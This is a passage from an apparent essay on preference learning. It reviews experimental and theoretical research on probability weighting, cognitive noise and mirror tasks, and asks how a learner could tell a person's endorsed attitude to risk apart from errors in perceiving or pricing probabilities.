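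McGranaghan and colleagues propose that people value a gamble for its "upside potential", trading off the total chance of winning something against how good the winnings would be. Their model is consistent with people taking risks on small chances of a gain and avoiding them on large ones. So a person who read every probability correctly could still show this pattern in simple gambles because of what they care about. This makes an endorsed inverse-S more plausible, but the model came after the data it explains, and people varied a lot, with the most common individual pattern making up only 15% of observations. If the model is right, a learner that fits only a function of probability may not capture what the person wants from gambles with several prizes.

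### The case that insensitivity is a limit

The economist Peter Wakker and others instead think the curve's elevation reflects motivation, a general liking or disliking of uncertain prospects, while its flatness is cognitive. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, describe this insensitivity as "prior to any preference" and as a lack of understanding of uncertainty. People who don't discriminate well between levels of likelihood treat too many of them as roughly fifty-fifty, and on this view they don't choose to do so.

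Baillon and colleagues made these claims mainly about ambiguity, where the odds are unknown, but they see insensitivity there as an extension of the inverse-S found with known odds. To measure it, they fit a straight line through the weights and find how far the line is above zero at p = 0 and below one at p = 1. The sum of these two gaps is the index of insensitivity, and the difference between them is the index of pessimism.

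For the person who adds 9% for the best payout and 9% for the worst, both gaps are 0.09, so insensitivity is 0.18 and pessimism is zero. These gaps are also the extra weights on the best and worst outcomes. For this person, then, Lopes's security and potential and Wakker's insensitivity describe the same 18%, and no measurement of the curve could favour one description over the other.

In two experiments about losses, Baillon and colleagues had participants learn the chance of a loss from two advisers. When both advisers gave the same range, 20 percentage points wide, people responded less to changes in likelihood than they did with exact probabilities, as expected if poor understanding flattens the curve. When the advisers gave different exact figures, people seemed more sensitive than usual. Baillon and colleagues attribute this to belief, because people put more trust in an adviser who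 expressed certainty, and direct measures of belief in the second experiment supported this explanation. In these cases, changes in slope seem to come from how people handled information. However, participants also showed an inverse-S curve when the probabilities were exact, and the comparison can't show how much of that curve they would have defended.

The shape of a person's weighting is therefore evidence of whether they misperceive probabilities, but not proof. Limits on perception tend to flatten the curve, whereas an attitude could bend it in many ways. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people who misperceive probabilities have an inverse-S curve, compared with three in ten of those who endorse their weighting. A learner that started at even odds and saw an inverse-S would put the chance of misperception at 75%. If the ticket is worth $5 to someone who misperceives and $13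 to someone who endorses, it is worth $7 on average. The adviser should buy it at $6 and decline at $12, but a quarter of the people for whom it declines at $12 would have had good reason to buy.

### What would an endorsed weighting look like?

Buchak argues that when we choose for other people, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. An adviser who knows only that the person pays $13 for a 5% chance has to decide whether that counts as knowing their attitude, and needs more information to do so. The idea of a risk function suggests some things the adviser could look for.

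One is stability across equivalent formats. A risk function takes a probability as its input, so it must give 5%, 1 in 20 and a picture of 5 coloured squares out of 100 the same weight. If the person pays $13 for the ticket in one format and $8 in another, at least one of those prices reflects something other than r. But a misperception can also be stable, if it arises after the person has turned every format into the same vague sense of "unlikely". And an endorsed attitude can seem unstable, because a picture may remind the person of a consequence they had forgotten.

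It is also unclear how far stability should extend. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt discusses whether a single risk function should apply to all of a person's choices. Buchak leaves open whether we need to know a person's attitude in general, in the relevant area of life or only for the choice at hand. Someone who is careful about surgery and adventurous with small bets may endorse both attitudes, so the learner should compare the person's choices across formats of the same gamble before treating a difference between gambles as an error.

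An endorsed weighting should also persist after the person learns what the probabilities mean and where the choices lead. But people can stick to a price out of habit or pride, and they can change a price without changing their weighting, as the hundred tickets from the first section show. Suppose the person fully endorses the inverse-S and applies it to all hundred tickets together, as one large gamble on independent draws. The total could be a few hundred dollars above or below $500. The extra weight on unusually good totals is largely offset by the extra weight on unusually bad ones, so under the same curve the whole set is worth about $510, or $5.10 a ticket. Someone who pays $13 for one ticket and then, on learning that a hundred are on offer, refuses to pay more than $5.10 each has not changed their attitude to risk, so the learner would be wrong to conclude that the $13 was a mistake.

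Finally, a person who endorses a weighting can often give reasons for it. Buchak describes Alice and Bob, who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but would rather not risk ending up with nothing. Alice's reason concerns the value of money, and only Bob's concerns risk. A lottery player who says "I enjoy a week of hoping" is more like Alice, because the ticket provides the hope, so its value belongs in the utility function u.

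A person's reasons are useful because they imply how that person should make other choices. Someone who claims to care especially about the best and worst outcomes should care less about the middle one. With three equally likely prizes, the inverse-S makes an extra dollar worth about 43 cents on the lowest prize, 23 cents on the middle one and 35 cents on the highest. If the person values the extra dollar equally in all three places, the reason they gave doesn't explain their choices. But people are good at inventing reasons for what they have already done, and even a sincere reason may depend on the misperception itself, as when someone buys a lottery ticket because "somebody has to win". Other people hold a considered attitude to risk for years without being able to put it into words.

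## Does noisy perception of probability explain the pattern?

If people misperceive probabilities, we need to explain how they could misperceive a number printed in front of them, and why their errors should run towards the middle. People who read "5%" correctly may still have only a vague sense of how large that chance is, and they need that sense to price a gamble. Several economists and psychologists now argue that this vagueness distorts the prices people give. They call it cognitive noise, meaning random imprecision in how the mind represents or combines quantities. On their account, people's prices can follow an inverse-S curve without any special attitude to risk.

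### How noise pulls estimates towards the middle

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, assume that the mind holds a probability as a noisy signal of its log-odds:

s = logit p + e,

where e is a random error with mean zero and variance ν². Log-odds fit the way people discriminate between probabilities. Telling 5% from 10% is easier than telling 40% from 45%, and the gap between the first pair is 0.75 in log-odds, compared with 0.20 for the second.

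The person also has some idea, before seeing the gamble, of which probabilities tend to come up. Suppose this prior is a normal distribution in log-odds, with mean m and variance σ². Bayes' rule then combines the signal and the prior into the estimate

k·s + (1 − k)·m, where k = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Without noise, k is 1 and the person relies on the signal alone. As noise grows, k falls and the prior pulls the estimate towards m.

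With a prior centred on one half, m is zero, so the person multiplies the signal by k. If k = 0.6, the log-odds of 5% shrink from −2.944 to −1.767, which converts back to 14.6%. By the same calculation, the person treats 95% as 85.4%. If they have no special attitude to risk, they will typically pay $14.60 for the 5% chance of $100 and $85.40 for the 95% chance.

This is the two-parameter curve from the first section, with k as its slope. A k of 0.65 nearly reproduces the prices in the running example. The prior sets the curve's elevation. If the prior is centred on 30%, the curve crosses the diagonal there, and someone who merely expects poor odds looks like a pessimist.

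Shrinking the estimate is a sensible response to noise. If most gambles have middling probabilities, many that feel like 5% have larger probabilities that noise has made feel small. A person who took every signal at face value would therefore make bigger errors on average. But the adjustment produces an error when the chance really is 5%. An adviser that reads the 5% exactly has no noise to correct for and so no reason to copy the adjustment.

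### Two predictions

The noise account links the shape of the curve to how consistently a person answers. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, so the person expects about two-thirds of probabilities to lie between 18% and 82%. The table shows what two people with different amounts of noise would pay for the 5% ticket if they priced it many times.

| Noise, ν | Slope, k | Typical price | Middle two-thirds of prices |
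|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | $8.70 | $5.00 to $14.70 |
| 1.22 | 0.6 | $14.60 | $7.60 to $26.30 |

A person with noisier perception has a flatter curve and, while k is above one half, more erratic prices. Once k falls below one half, more noise makes the prices more consistent again, because the person relies mostly on the prior instead of the signal.

The account also predicts the curve moves when a person gets used to a different range of probabilities. If a run of long shots moved the centre of the prior from 50% to 20%, someone with k = 0.6 would treat 5% as 8.9% and 95% as 77.1%.

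If attitudes to risk were fixed, we would expect neither effect, because r should be the same whether a person is tired or rested, and whatever gambles came before.

### People who doubt their answers respond less

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested the link between noise and flatness by asking people how much they doubted the prices they put on gambles. In an online experiment, 500 people priced gambles with between a 1% and a 99% chance of winning $15 to $25. After each price, they reported how certain they were that they valued the gamble within 50 cents of it. Someone who was 70% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. People expressed some doubt about 83% of their prices.

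When people reported no uncertainty, each extra percentage point of probability raised their price by 0.73% of the prize on average. At 50% uncertainty, it raised the price by only about 0.40%. More uncertain people paid more for unlikely prizes and less for likely ones. In an earlier experiment with 700 people that included losses, uncertainty was associated with all four parts of the fourfold pattern. People who reported more uncertainty also gave less consistent prices when the same gamble came up twice, as the noise account predicts, but the correlation was only 0.27.

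Enke and Graeber then made the gambles harder to evaluate. For some participants, they replaced the probability with a sum, such as "(7×6/2 − 11)%", which equals 10%. This raised reported uncertainty by 45% and flattened the curve. In the earlier experiment, they told people that the computer would draw the chance of winning at random from a range extending five percentage points either side of a stated figure. This left the overall chance unchanged but raised reported uncertainty by 23% and again flattened the curve.

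The effect of the sums is hard to explain by attitudes alone, because a considered attitude to a 10% chance should not depend on whether people had to work out the 10%. The effect of the random draw is less clear-cut, since people may dislike having one chance stacked on another. But that dislike would lower prices at every probability, and the actual prices moved towards the middle.

The same link between uncertainty and weak responses appears outside gambling. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 experiments on decisions such as how much to save at a given interest rate, how much to work at a given wage and how much to give to a stranger. In 93% of them, people responded significantly less to the relevant quantity when they were more uncertain about their decision. On average, the response was a third weaker at 50% uncertainty than at zero. Raising the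 rewards tenfold made little difference.

Eight of the tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a tax schedule, and people responded too weakly to the numbers in these as well. Attitudes to risk can't explain a weak response to a tax schedule. If people respond too weakly to many kinds of numbers, they probably do the same with probabilities. This makes it more likely that noise flattens the weighting curve, but it doesn't show by how much.

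### Recent gambles change the slope

Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, tested whether recent experience changes the shape of the curve. According to their theory, efficient coding, the mind has limited capacity to represent probabilities and uses most of it for the ones it expects to encounter often. People who have recently seen many chances near 50% should therefore become better at telling 48% from 52%, and their curve should become steeper there.

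In their experiment, people priced 30 gambles to win $25 and then six test gambles. Frydman and Jin varied the probabilities in the first 30 between groups, but gave the groups they compared the same test gambles. They analysed prices from 532 people. For test probabilities between 38% and 62%, an extra percentage point was worth 30 cents to people who had first seen middling probabilities and 18 cents to people who had first seen extreme ones. For test probabilities between 11% and 31%, it was worth about 15 cents to people who had first seen low probabilities and 5 cents to people who had first seen middling ones. At high probabilities, the difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. It was significant in a similar experiment with 600 other people.

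Someone who valued the gambles at their average payout would pay 25 cents for each extra point. The flat middle of the curve disappeared for people who had just priced 30 gambles with middling chances. They paid slightly more than 25 cents a point, and people in the other sample paid almost exactly 25 cents. The flat middle is hard to see as a settled attitude if half an hour of practice or less can remove it.

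Even after practice, both groups in the middle range valued an even chance of $25 at only about $8, well below its average payout of $12.50. The experiment also provides little evidence about long shots, because people did not overpay for small chances in the first place. They valued an 11% chance of $25 at about $2.40, a little below its average payout of $2.75.

Halfway through the first 30 gambles, Frydman and Jin also asked people which probabilities they expected to see next. People who expected more low probabilities later responded more strongly to differences between low probabilities. The corresponding results for medium and high probabilities were weaker.

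The direction of the shift is a problem for the simple shrinkage formula. If a prior centred on recent gambles pulls estimates towards itself, people used to middling chances should overprice low ones, but they underpriced them. Frydman and Jin's regression implies that these people priced a 31% chance of $25 at about $3.40, compared with $5.20 for people used to low chances. They also paid more for high chances than people used to high chances did. Perhaps a 31% chance seems low to people who have recently seen many chances near 50%.

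Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, did find a pull towards recent experience, but in a task without gambles. They showed 26 people arrays of black and white dots and asked what percentage were one colour. Two percentages came up especially often, and people's estimates drifted towards both, whereas efficient coding predicts a drift away from common values. When the researchers fitted a model that let the prior and the precision of the signal vary separately, the prior had adapted to the new percentages but the precision had not.

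Recent experience changed people's responses in both experiments, but in different ways. This may be because the tasks differ. People who see dots have to estimate the percentage, while people pricing a gamble are given the percentage, such as "31%", and have to decide how much the gamble is worth.

### Why precision at the ends matters

Tong and colleagues also looked for the source of the inverse-S in older data. They used dot estimates from 86 people, gamble prices from 75, and about 187,000 choices between gambles from 153. They estimated from the data how precisely people represent each probability, rather than assuming log-odds. In all three datasets, precision was highest near 0% and 100% and lowest in the middle.

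Uneven precision can bend the curve even if the person expects all probabilities to be equally common. Near 5%, noise grows as the probability rises. A signal that feels like 5% is therefore more likely to come from a somewhat larger probability, where perception is noisier, than from a smaller one, so the best estimate is above 5%. Near 95%, the same reasoning gives an estimate below 95%. The distortion disappears at 0% and 100%, which fits the finding that people don't pay for impossible prizes. Models with equal precision everywhere predict large distortions close to 0% and 100%, and they fitted the data poorly.

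The dot estimates are the most direct evidence here that perception can produce an inverse-S, because estimating a percentage doesn't involve an attitude to risk. The gamble data are weaker evidence, because Tong and colleagues assumed that the entire bend in the weights came from perception. Under that assumption, a person with accurate perception and a curved risk function would also have seemed to have high precision at the ends of the probability scale.

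### Reading the number or pricing the gamble?

Noise could enter when people price a gamble, after they have read the probability correctly. In Enke and Graeber's own model, people have a vague sense of what the gamble is worth to them and mix it with a default answer, which Enke and Graeber estimated at about 43% of the prize. Someone who gives the default a weight of 0.2 prices a 5% chance of $100 at 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $43, or $12.60, and a 95% chance at $84.60. These are almost the prices in the running example, even though this person misread neither probability. Someone who values gambles correctly four times out of five and otherwise guesses, with guesses averaging $43, would pay the same on average.

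Khaw and colleagues point out that an experimenter who varies only the probability can't tell these accounts apart, because the gamble's value changes along with it. They therefore varied both the probability and the amount at stake. They had 28 students price gambles with chances from 5% to 95% of winning or losing amounts from $5.55 to $22.20, and showed each gamble eight times. Then they fitted a model in which people try to maximise their average winnings but have a noisy sense of the probability, the amount at stake and the price they name.

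They compared models by Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one model over another. The data favoured the full model by a factor of 21 over one without noise in the prize, by more than 10^17 over one without noise in the named price, and by more than 10^166 over one without noise in the probability. A model in which people calculate the expected value exactly but recall it imprecisely did almost as badly as the one without noise in the probability.

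These numbers show only that people respond to probability in a nonlinear way, which nobody disputes. The model without noise in the probability has no risk function either, so nothing in it can bend the curve in the right way. A better test is the comparison with prospect theory, which favored the full noise model by a factor of 17 billion. But the versions of prospect theory that Khaw and colleagues fitted have a fixed curve and random error only in the answer, so they don't allow for someone who both perceives probabilities noisily and has a curved attitude to risk.

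The noise model has an advantage partly because it accounts for the effect of prize size. The students bid a smaller share of the prize when the prize was larger, especially when the chance of winning was small. The model predicts this because people who perceive amounts imprecisely judge large prizes to be closer to the usual size than they are. It also explains why people seem to like long shots more often when they name a price than when they choose between the gamble and a sure amount. Someone who says a ticket is worth $13 may still choose $10 over the ticket, so a learner should not treat stated prices as a full guide to choices.

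The adviser doesn't need to determine which of these kinds of noise is affecting people's choices, because none of them belongs in the endorsed weighting. But Enke and Graeber say people may also be uncertain because they don't know their own preferences. Such people may have no settled risk function for the learner to recover, and a clearer display or a calculator wouldn't give them one.

### Reasonable distrust of stated odds

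The person might also doubt that the 5% is correct. Outside the laboratory, stated probabilities come from advertisements, forecasts and doctors, and many are wrong. Enke and Graeber trace this account to the economist Kip Viscusi (1989) and to John Fennell and Roland Baddeley (2012), who modelled people as treating a stated probability as imperfect information about the true one.

Suppose someone trusts a stated 5% as much as a record of 40 past draws, two of them winners. Their general experience of gambles counts as another ten draws, five of them winners. Together that makes seven winners in 50, or 14%. A stated 95% becomes 43 in 50, or 86%. These estimates nearly match those of the noisy person with k = 0.6, though the person who made them perceived the stated numbers perfectly and reasoned well.

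If the source is unreliable, the adviser should shrink the 5% too, by as much as the source's record warrants. But if the adviser has good reason to trust the number, a person who shared that reason would want the adviser to use 5%. Distrust is therefore a belief about the source rather than an attitude to risk, and the adviser should replace it with the best available estimate.

Distrust doesn't fit the experiments as well as noise does. It wouldn't explain why people price the same gamble differently each time, or why they trust 10% less when it is written as a sum, unless they doubt their own arithmetic. Someone who suspects that a lottery is rigged would also lower both the 5% and the 95%, so distrust would move both towards the middle only if it came from ignorance about the source. An experimenter could test for distrust by letting people inspect the draw, for example by counting five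 red balls in a bag of 100. That should straighten a distrustful person's curve, but the curve of someone with a vague sense of 5% would stay bent.

### How much of the curve is noise?

Enke and Graeber conclude that bounded rationality explains why people's attitude to risk appears to vary with probability. Their strongest evidence is that when people reported no uncertainty, the median price was almost exactly the average payout. On that measure, noise accounts for nearly all of the apparent variation.

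Their averages suggest a smaller share. A full response to probability would have a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.73 even when people reported no uncertainty. At 50% uncertainty, the slope was about 0.6 short of 1. Reported uncertainty accounts for a little over half of that shortfall, and for just under two-fifths of the shortfall at 25% uncertainty. The rest could reflect attitude, noise that people are unaware of, or a few confident people with very unusual prices.

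The correlation with reported uncertainty does not by itself show error, because a risk attitude could produce both the uncertainty and the bend. Someone who cares only about average winnings can multiply 5% by $100 and be sure of the answer, but someone torn between hope and fear has no such formula. Enke and colleagues make a similar point about sharing money with a stranger, which would be an easy decision for people who cared only about themselves. They say their results don't rule out unusual preferences. Experiments from 2026 also suggest that people who report low confidence often don't think they have made a mistake.

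In the 30 experiments, most of the correlation came from the same people responding less on the decisions they were less sure of. If it came only from differences between types of people, it would be just as strong when comparing each person's average uncertainty with their overall responsiveness, but it was about three-quarters weaker in that comparison. Together with the effect of the sums, this is strong evidence that difficulty flattens the curve. But making a gamble harder shows only what added difficulty does. The original gamble might have been easy enough that most of the bend that remains without the added difficulty is attitude.

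Noise probably explains much, and perhaps most, of the flatness when people price gambles in experiments. The case is weaker for elevation, because the people in Frydman and Jin's experiment who had learned to respond fully to middling probabilities still priced an even chance far below its average payout, as cautious people would.

A learner can do better than apply an average share to everyone, because a person's inconsistency contains information about their noise. Suppose someone's curve has a slope of 0.6 and their repeated prices, converted to log-odds, have a standard deviation of 0.5. They would price an even chance of $100 between $38 and $62 about two-thirds of the time. If all the noise is in reading the probability, a flatter risk function reduces the slope and the scatter in the same proportion. Dividing 0.5 by 0.6 therefore gives the noise, ν = 0.83, whatever the person's attitude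 to risk. To calculate k from ν, the learner also needs to know how widely the person expects probabilities to vary.

| Middle two-thirds of expected probabilities | Slope of perception, k | Slope of risk function | Endorsed price of the 5% ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 73% | 0.59 | 1.02 | $4.80 |
| 18% to 82% | 0.76 | 0.79 | $9.00 |
| 12% to 88% | 0.85 | 0.70 | $11.20 |

All three people pay $14.60 for the ticket and are equally inconsistent. The adviser should decline the ticket at $6 for the person who expects a narrow range of probabilities and buy it for the other two. The learner could ask people what range they expect, as Frydman and Jin did, although few people find it easy to give a probability distribution over probabilities. It would also have to allow for noise in the prices people name. Otherwise, if some of the scatter comes from that noise, the learner will overestimate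 how badly the person perceives probabilities and remove part of a risk attitude that they would have kept.

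## Does the pattern remain when risk is removed?

If trouble with numbers distorts the prices people put on gambles, it should also distort the prices they put on payments that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to price both gambles and riskless payments that look like gambles.

### The same boxes with and without chance

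Each task showed 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the risky version, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, so the person had a 90% chance of $25. In the riskless version, it opened every box, added up the money and divided by 100, so the person received $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls the riskless version a deterministic mirror because it is laid out like the gamble but always pays the gamble's expected value.

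A mirror involves no risk, so no attitude to risk could justify pricing this one at anything but $22.50. The risk function r plays no part in the price, and any deviation is an error. For example, the mirror of the 5% ticket has $100 in five boxes and nothing in the other 95. It is worth $5, so someone who pays $13 for it overpays by $8. If people make the same errors with gambles, their mirror prices give a learner the known point it needs to separate r from π.

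In Oprea's main sample, 184 people recruited online priced 12 gambles and the 12 matching mirrors. Eight of the gambles offered a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of winning or losing $25. People priced these in the usual fourfold pattern and priced the mirrors almost the same way. They overvalued the mirror with money in 10 boxes and undervalued the mirror with money in 90. Overall, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

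People who strayed further from expected value with mirrors also strayed further with gambles. The correlation was 0.62, so differences in mirror prices account for about 38% of the variance between people in the gambles. The true correlation is probably higher, because both measures are noisy. If the whole curve reflects an attitude to risk, people should show the pattern clearly with gambles but not with mirrors. Only 14% did. The largest group, 59%, showed it at least as strongly with mirrors as with gambles.

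The results barely changed when Oprea replaced the 100 boxes with four, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea suggests that many people avoid the effort of working out how to approach the problem and settle for a rough impression.

The pattern was weaker in both versions among 113 students who had more training and played for five times the stakes, and it was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. If the same ratio held for the 5% ticket, an adviser would remove 82% of the extra $8, leaving an endorsed price of about $6.40, and would buy the $6 ticket. Removing 97% would leave about $5.20, and the adviser would turn the ticket down.

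### Did people know the mirrors were riskless?

Someone who mistakes a riskless mirror for a gamble will bring the same risk attitude to both, so matching prices don't show that they made an error with the gamble. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued in 2025 that this happened often in Oprea's experiment. Simonsohn summarised their reanalysis on the blog Data Colada.

Before pricing anything, participants answered practice questions about 50 boxes with $16 in each and 50 empty ones. One question asked how likely they were to receive $16. The correct answer is 50% for the gamble and 0% for the mirror, which always pays $8. Across the gamble and mirror questions, 75% of participants made at least one error. Among the other 25%, the median price of each mirror was at or very close to its expected value, while median prices for the gambles still followed the fourfold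 pattern.

Many participants also gave prices that make no sense under any theory. About 21% valued a smaller chance of the same prize more than a larger one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. The figure was 12.4% even among people who made no errors on the practice questions. Simonsohn concludes that such a confused sample can't show how much of the pattern in earlier, clearer experiments was error.

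Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the result for error-free participants depends on using medians. Their mean prices for mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of the fourfold pattern, and their mirror and gamble prices were about as strongly correlated as in the full sample. Oprea also says the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half during this training. Only 10% of participants gave the gamble answer on all three mirror questions that could reveal whether they mistook mirrors for gambles.

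Oprea also notes that people who made more practice errors priced both gambles and mirrors further from expected value. Mistaking mirrors for gambles would distort only the mirror prices, so Oprea takes the errors mainly as a sign of low effort, which would affect both.

### Careless answers look like probability weighting

To illustrate the dispute over means and medians, suppose 80% of people price the 10% mirror correctly at $2.50, and the rest pick a random amount between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the mean price is $4.50, but the median is still $2.50. For the 90% mirror, the mean is $20.50 and the median is the correct $22.50. The mean prices trace an inverse-S even though most people make no mistake and the others have no systematic bias.

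In *"Complexity" 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defends the median, arguing that the question is about people rather than dollars. Only about 3% of people priced the 10% mirror near its mean price. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea objects that medians hide how lopsided the errors are, since people were three times as likely to err in the direction of the fourfold pattern as in the opposite direction.

However, random answers would be just as lopsided. On a list from $0 to $25, 90% of the range lies above the correct $2.50 for a 10% chance, and 75% lies above the correct $6.25 for a 25% chance. For large chances, most of the range lies below the correct value. Across Oprea's eight gambles for $25, random answers would fall on the side that fits the pattern more than 80% of the time. The three-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of a shared shortcut. Carelessness could also explain some of the correlation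 across people, because someone who isn't paying attention gives answers closer to the middle for both mirrors and gambles.

This makes the 97% figure a poor guide to people who weren't careless. In the error-free group, the typical person valued the mirrors correctly and still overpaid for long shots, so a general failure to combine shares with prizes can't explain the overpayment. The careless people's choices still don't show a risk attitude they endorse, since nobody endorses a price they picked at random.

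Asking people to choose between two options removes much of the problem, because random choices pull the results towards an even split. Wu ran such an experiment with clearer instructions. Data Colada reports that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with the corresponding mirrors. Only about half of the participants took the 10% gamble, so they didn't clearly favour long shots. Oprea, however, cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles.

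### Would shared errors count against prospect theory?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's results support prospect theory, although many readers took them as a refutation. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on general principles of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature against a reference point. They expected similar patterns outside gambling, and they wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker says that if people misprice mirrors in the way the theory describes, then it applies to more than choices under risk.

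Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what is good for the person by their own standards, while economists often use it for whatever the person chooses. In the economists' sense, a person who pays $13 for the 5% ticket prefers the ticket to $12, even if paying that much is a mistake. So prospect theory can predict the price correctly without giving the adviser a reason to pay it.

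Wakker thinks the theory is useful to an adviser for a different purpose. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts estimate probability weighting and loss aversion to remove them from people's stated preferences. A learner following this approach would fit the curve and then price the ticket at $5, assuming linear utility. But this approach assumes from the start that the whole curve is an error. Kahneman and Tversky's view that the pattern is irrational doesn't show that a particular person would give it up, and Buchak's theory would let some people keep at least part of it.

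### Three tests and three verdicts

Matching risky choices with riskless errors is one of several ways to look for mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared it with two others in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently. A preference learner should correct these choices.

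Bernheim and colleagues studied two patterns related to the inverse-S, rather than the inverse-S itself. Small-stakes risk aversion is the tendency to turn down modest gambles even when they pay more on average. The common ratio effect is the tendency to take more risk when the chances of both prizes shrink by the same factor.

The curve in the running example produces the common ratio effect. Suppose this person can choose between $23 for sure and an 80% chance of $30. With α = 0.65, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.686, so the gamble is worth $20.57 and the person takes the $23. If both chances are divided by five, a 20% chance of $23 is worth $5.89 and a 16% chance of $30 is worth $6.81, so the person switches to the larger prize. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because dividing both chances by five divides both expected utilities by five and leaves their order unchanged.

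Besides probability weighting, a separate cost for a gamble's complexity can produce the effect, as Dong and Mononen (2026) show in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*.

In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30, with chances from 10% to 90%. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected value in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who maximised expected value would take the sure amount 50% of the time. The person in the running example would take it 60% of the time, always choosing it when the chance was 50% or more and never when it was 10% or 20%. Participants took it about 75% of the time, and tended to choose it even when the chance of winning was low. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people's caution and their underweighting of large chances than about why anyone overpays for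 long shots.

Bernheim and colleagues first tested whether people understood the options by having some participants fill in a table of the possible payments and their chances before each choice. Participants got 11% of the tables for gambles wrong. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when the table was right and 67% when it was wrong. The common ratio effect was also larger when the table was right, at 15 percentage points compared with 8. By this test, neither pattern comes from misunderstanding the gamble. But in riskless tasks, where one answer is always correct, the test failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices.

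For the second test, participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They took the sure amount 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50, compared with 78% otherwise. The common ratio effect also reversed, from 19 percentage points in the usual direction to 15 in the opposite direction. If low confidence indicates a mistake, people who make it are being less cautious than most.

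The third test matched the gambles with riskless tasks in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a product such as 0.8 × $30. Someone who calculated the amounts correctly would show neither pattern. But participants who had not first filled in a table chose the option corresponding to the sure amount 64% of the time, compared with 76% in the real gambles. They also showed a counterpart of the common ratio effect of 14 percentage points, close to the 17 in the gambles, so by this test both patterns are mistakes.

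### What does low confidence mean?

To find out why the confidence test led to the opposite conclusion, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to explain their doubts. For half of the gambles they were unsure about, their top reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. For only 22%, the top reason was a possible mistake, such as misreading the options or relying on a shortcut. In the riskless tasks, the figure was 52%. People who give the same confidence score can therefore be worried about a mistake in one task and about bad luck in another.

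Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, suspected that people who gave the top reason, not knowing what they would get, meant something else. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. The same reason was again the main one in about half of the cases. In 74% of these, people said the risk had made it hard to tell which option was best, not just that they were unsure of the payout. Guessing would pull this figure towards 50%, so the true share may be higher.

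In a large set of existing data, Enke and Graeber also found that people contradicted themselves more often when a gamble's payouts were more spread out. This supports the idea that risk makes choices difficult, but it doesn't show that the choices are wrong. They agree that low confidence alone doesn't identify mistakes, and suggest that many unsure people have only imperfect information about which option is best for them.

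A preference learner should therefore not discard a choice just because the person felt unsure. It could ask whether they doubt their reading of the odds, their calculation, or how much risk they want to take. An adviser can correct a misreading or a miscalculation, but doubt about how much risk to take makes the learner's estimate of r less certain.

### Matching after the confusion is gone

Bernheim and colleagues list six ways that a match between risky and riskless choices can arise, and only three of them would mean that the risky choices are mistakes.

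| Why the riskless choices might show the pattern | Are the risky choices mistakes too? |
|---|---|
| People think the riskless task is a gamble | No |
| People misunderstand both tasks in a similar way | Yes |
| People take the same shortcut in both | Yes |
| People use their attitude to risk as a shortcut for a riskless sum | No |
| People make the same errors of calculation in both | Yes |
| People distrust their own sums and avoid options that need them | No |

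If confusion causes the match, making the absence of risk obvious should weaken it. Bernheim and colleagues tried this in several ways. In the table, each "sure amount" column gives the share of choices for the sure amount or its riskless counterpart. Someone who maximised expected value would have a share of 50%. The common ratio effect is in percentage points.

| Version of the experiment | Gambles: sure amount | Gambles: common ratio effect | Riskless: "sure amount" | Riskless: "common ratio effect" | Riskless choices that were wrong |
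|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all choices | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 | 24% |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 | 11% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 | 20% |
| Layout like Oprea's, no reminder | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 | 31% |
| Layout like Oprea's, with reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 | 27% |

People stayed about as cautious with gambles in every version, but the matching lean in the riskless tasks shrank. In the first version, the riskless lean was 14 points above an even split, just over half the 26-point lean in the gambles. In the last version, it was 3 points, about an eighth of the lean in the gambles. The last two versions are important because they address a possible problem with Bernheim and colleagues' original layout, which gave people a ready-made sum. Oprea thinks the hard part is setting up the problem, so a ready-made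 sum might have removed the difficulty that causes the errors. The later layout told people only that the computer would add up all the tickets and divide by 100.

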